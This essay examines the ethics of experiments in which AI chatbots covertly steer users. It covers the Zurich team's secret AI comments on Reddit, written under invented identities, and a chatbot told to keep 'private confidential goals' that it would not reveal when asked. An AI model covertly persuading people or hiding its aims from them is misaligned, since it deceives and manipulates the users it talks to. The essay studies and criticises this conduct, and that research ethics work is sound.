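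According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A low-stakes experiment would probably not meet that threshold. The Act also exempts AI systems built and used solely for scientific research, and testing before release unless it takes place in real-world conditions. A company that tested covert steering on users of a chatbot already on the market could not rely on either exemption.

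### The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. On 26 April 2025, its moderators announced that researchers from the University of Zurich had been secretly posting AI-generated comments there. The researchers had told the moderators about the study (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*).

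Over about four months, the accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI. They received 137 "deltas", which posters give to comments that change their view, or about one for every 13 comments. The count doesn't show how many views would have changed without the bots.

Some accounts also claimed false identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that these included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. People who post on the forum ask for opposing arguments, but not for invented experiences. The false identities also make the deltas harder to interpret, because a reader may have found the supposed experience convincing rather than the argument.

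Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and apologised. They defended the study by saying that disclosing the use of AI would have made it unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the topic's importance to society justified breaking the rule.

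Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reported that the moderators called the study "psychological manipulation". One moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum gladly helps researchers, especially those who ask first. This team had not asked, and it had manipulated members instead of only observing them. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, said that such deception was not low risk and had caused harm. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University argued that the study had also damaged the forum, because members could no longer trust that they were talking to people.

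The moderators complained to the university, whose ethics commission investigated and formally warned the lead researcher. The moderators also asked the university to block publication. The university answered that it didn't have the power to do so, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the insights were important and the risks minimal.

According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university later said that the results would not be published and that it was investigating how the researchers had conducted the study. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action. All the accounts the moderators listed were suspended.

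The Common Rule's conditions for waiving consent are a useful standard for judging the study, even though they are American. The researchers argued that the study was impracticable without deception, and the university argued that the risk was minimal. Neither argument answers the objection that members had a right to refuse and were given no chance to do so.

### What the main experiments told participants

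Three of the largest steering experiments obtained some form of agreement in advance, but they differed in what they told people before and after:

| Experiment | Before | Ethical review | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | A cover story, such as testing an investment platform | Google DeepMind's internal committee, chaired by independent academics | Video, written explanation and compulsory quiz |
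| Salvi and colleagues | Participants had agreed to studies involving deception when using the recruitment site Prolific | Princeton's review board approved it | Explanation of the purpose and of which books were sponsored |
| Velez and colleagues | A consent form mentioned possible exposure to persuasive information | Yale and Columbia judged it exempt | No debriefing reported |

Akbulut and colleagues deceived participants about much more than the chatbot's hidden goal. They invented the charities, investment funds and health supplements, and they prohibited participants from leaving the browser window to stop them from looking up the charities.

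Salvi and colleagues also misled participants by accident. They had promised each participant the e-book of their choice, but found after collecting the data that they couldn't deliver the books, so they paid the retail price to each participant who was due a book. Nobody knew about the problem during the study, so it can't have affected participants' choices.

In the eight-week experiment on basic income, the covert instruction was headed "Private confidential goals". When the researchers tested the platform's default model by asking about its instructions, it did not reveal them, so participants who became suspicious could not count on the chatbot for an honest answer.

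Velez and colleagues don't say which exemption Yale and Columbia applied. If they used the one for deception, participants had to agree in advance to being unaware or misled. A warning about persuasive information makes clear that people may read arguments, but not that their own assistant may hide an aim. Eight weeks is also hard to describe as brief, although each covert remark was short.

The paper doesn't mention a debriefing, so readers can't tell whether the researchers ever told participants what the chatbot had been doing. A debriefing before the planned second survey would have spoiled its results, but the researchers no longer had that reason to wait once they cancelled the survey.

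### Comparing the safeguards

A study can combine several safeguards, since each has a different weakness:

| Safeguard | In a study of the flat chatbot | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advance agreement to unspecified deception | She agrees that the researchers may mislead her about the purpose | People who agree may be unusually trusting, or unusually suspicious |
| General warning | The form says she may meet persuasive content | She may watch for it, or not realise that it means the chatbot |
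| Low-stakes topic | She advises an imaginary buyer | She may think less carefully than about her own home |
| Steering in opposite directions | Chance decides whether the chatbot favours buying or renting | Each person is still steered |
| Stopping rule | The study pauses after a set number of distressed users | It reacts only after some harm |
| Live safety alerts | A researcher steps in when a message suggests danger | Someone has to read private conversations |
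| Debriefing with a quiz | She must show that she understood what was done | Understanding may not undo the influence |

Advance agreement protects people's choice better than a vague warning because people know that the researchers are withholding something. Whole communities could also agree in advance. A commenter on the Retraction Watch article drew on the philosopher Sissela Bok's view that people can consent to a type of secret without learning its details. The Zurich team could have asked the forum's members whether they would accept any deceptive posts for research. The commenter expected them to refuse, but that is a poor reason not to ask.

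Invented topics make the deception easier to correct. Once participants in Akbulut and colleagues' health studies learn that a supplement doesn't exist, they can't buy it. The team's policy studies used real policies, so a changed opinion could affect a later vote. The researchers accept such limits on realism in general because they consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment.

Steering people in opposite directions protects the public more than it protects participants. In the eight-week experiment, the chatbot argued against basic income with 855 people who supported it and for it with 468 who opposed it, besides the neutral participants. In an unplanned analysis, the supporters moved 0.022 SD towards opposing it and the opponents moved 0.057 SD towards supporting it. Averaged over both groups, the net shift was

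(468 × 0.057 − 855 × 0.022) / (468 + 855) ≈ 0.006 SD

towards supporting it. The study therefore hardly changed the balance of opinion among its participants, but that doesn't help anyone who regrets being persuaded.

Researchers need to set the threshold for a stopping rule in advance. Suppose 1% of people in the control arm show signs of distress, and the steering arm will have 200 people. If steering makes no difference, the chance of six or more distressed people in that arm is about 2%. If it raises the rate to 4%, the chance is about 81%. The researchers could therefore pause the study at the sixth case in the steering arm. They can check after every conversation without adding false alarms, because the count never falls.

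Researchers can also build a stopping rule into the chatbot. In their test on social media, Velez and colleagues told it to stop advocating if a user showed distress, and never to discourage anyone from seeking professional help. During the main study, software immediately alerted the team to sensitive or unsafe exchanges so they could respond. Such alerts would probably miss ordinary steering, because a polite question about mortgage rates can steer a user without containing anything unsafe.

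### Whether debriefing undoes the influence

People can keep a belief after learning that its basis was false. In *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) had people try to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them false scores. They then explained that they had fixed the scores in advance. People with high scores still tended to rate their ability higher than those with low scores. Explaining to participants how such impressions outlast a correction generally removed the effect on their views of themselves.

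Correcting steering may be harder than correcting a false claim, because everything the chatbot told the user may be true. Telling the woman that the chatbot favoured buying doesn't show her what renting would have cost. A good debriefing would also give her the missing comparison and explain that the reasons she heard may still seem more important than they are. The disclosure by Salvi and colleagues included no such comparison, and most people who had kept their book still wanted it afterwards.

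The social media test shows that a slanted impression of the evidence can persist if it isn't corrected. Participants whose chatbot had presented only the benefits agreed less than those who heard both sides that scientists consider social media harmful. The gap was 0.19 SD at first and about 0.1 SD eight weeks later. By the final survey it was 0.07 SD and no longer statistically significant. The slanted impression outlasted most of the effect on participants' other answers.

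Akbulut and colleagues' quiz could show that participants understood the explanation. To test whether debriefing also reverses the steering, researchers could debrief a random half of each arm before a final rating and the other half after it. If the chatbot moved people 8 points towards buying when they had not yet been debriefed and 3 points when they had, debriefing removed about 63% of the effect.

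A study needs a large sample to show that no effect remains after debriefing. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, it needs about 770 debriefed people per arm to get a confidence interval of 2 points either way around the remaining difference. Participants may also understate any remaining influence, so their reasons and later choices are better evidence than another rating alone.

### Vulnerable users

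Under the HHS text, review boards should take particular care with children, prisoners, people with impaired decision-making capacity, and people at an economic or educational disadvantage. The exemption for deception doesn't extend to children. An adult who passes a screening survey may still be in crisis a month later, and long studies are likely to include such people. *Who's in Charge?* found severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300 conversations. At that rate, the 92,308 conversations in the covert arm of the eight-week experiment would have included about 300 such cases.

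Paying participants for each week of use can add to the risk, because it gives them a reason to keep talking to a chatbot that upsets them. Researchers can reduce this pressure by paying the full week's amount to anyone who stops partway through. They can also exclude people at high risk, but then the results won't apply to the users who may be easiest to harm. Interviews and existing records can provide some evidence about those users without exposing them to a chatbot designed to steer them.

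### Transcripts and the people named in them

A woman discussing a flat with a chatbot might mention her salary, her partner's debts and her landlord's name. Studies that replace people's everyday chatbot collect far more personal information. Velez and colleagues recruited people through voter records, linked their conversations to their survey answers, and invited them to upload a summary from their previous chatbot of their preferences and history. The researchers' dashboard displayed the transcripts, which is hard to avoid when a study uses live safety alerts.

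Users may describe other people, such as a partner or a landlord, who never agreed to take part in the study. Under the US Common Rule, a human subject includes any living individual about whom a researcher obtains identifiable private information, so someone a user describes could count as one without ever using the chatbot. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation gives extra protection to information about health or political opinions, both of which come up in ordinary chats.

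Researchers can ask participants to leave out names and have software replace any that remain before storing the text. Removing names isn't always enough, because a phrase like "my landlord, who owns the bakery downstairs" may identify the landlord to people who live nearby. The chatbot's replies need the same treatment, as they often repeat what the user wrote. Publishing only labels and statistics is safer, but it stops other researchers from checking the labels against the text.

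Consent forms under the Common Rule must tell people whether researchers may reuse their information once it no longer identifies them. LibreTexts' *APA Code of Ethics* allows psychologists to wait until the debriefing to ask for consent to use recordings if the study involves deception. Researchers who do this in voice studies should be ready to delete the recording of anyone who refuses.

### Publishing covert prompts

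Velez and colleagues published their covert instructions in full, so readers can see how restrained the persuasion was, repeat the experiment and judge whether the two sides received equal treatment. Auditors can use the instructions to learn what covert steering looks like in a chatbot's replies.

Publishing a prompt also gives others a tested way to steer users. The team had used software to refine the basic-income instruction until the chatbot raised the subject often and naturally. The risk seems small in this case, since the instruction hardly changed anyone's views and a company could easily write its own. The risk would be greater for a prompt that had proved effective and hard to notice, especially if the paper also showed whom it worked on best. Researchers could publish a description of such a prompt and give the full text only to people who need it to check the results.

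Ethical review may not settle concerns about misuse, because under the Common Rule, review boards are not supposed to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. Researchers and journals therefore have to consider misuse themselves.

### The case for and against covert studies

The main argument for covert studies is that people who know they are in an experiment may behave differently. Even the mild warning in the eight-week experiment may have made participants more resistant. Companies can change how their chatbots behave for millions of people without announcing it, and the Common Rule covers only research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. If academics never run covert studies, these companies may be the only ones who know how well covert steering works.

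Studying people without their knowledge takes away their chance to refuse, and the harm can spread to others who use the same forum or chatbot. It also removes many safeguards. Researchers can't screen people they have never met or be sure that a debriefing reaches them. They also can't ask people afterwards what they noticed, so a covert study can't measure unnoticed steering.

The Zurich team also had alternatives. It said that disclosure would have made its study unfeasible, but it could have approached the moderators first. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without posting anything. Velez and colleagues later showed that researchers can study covert steering with people who know they are in a study. Their design still had gaps, but they kept a chatbot's aim hidden for eight weeks from people who had agreed to take part.

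Researchers who want more natural behaviour could ask a chatbot's users to agree to occasional undisclosed tests over the coming year, with an explanation after each one. They would test only the users who agreed. Those users would know that a test might happen but not when, and most of their conversations would be ordinary.
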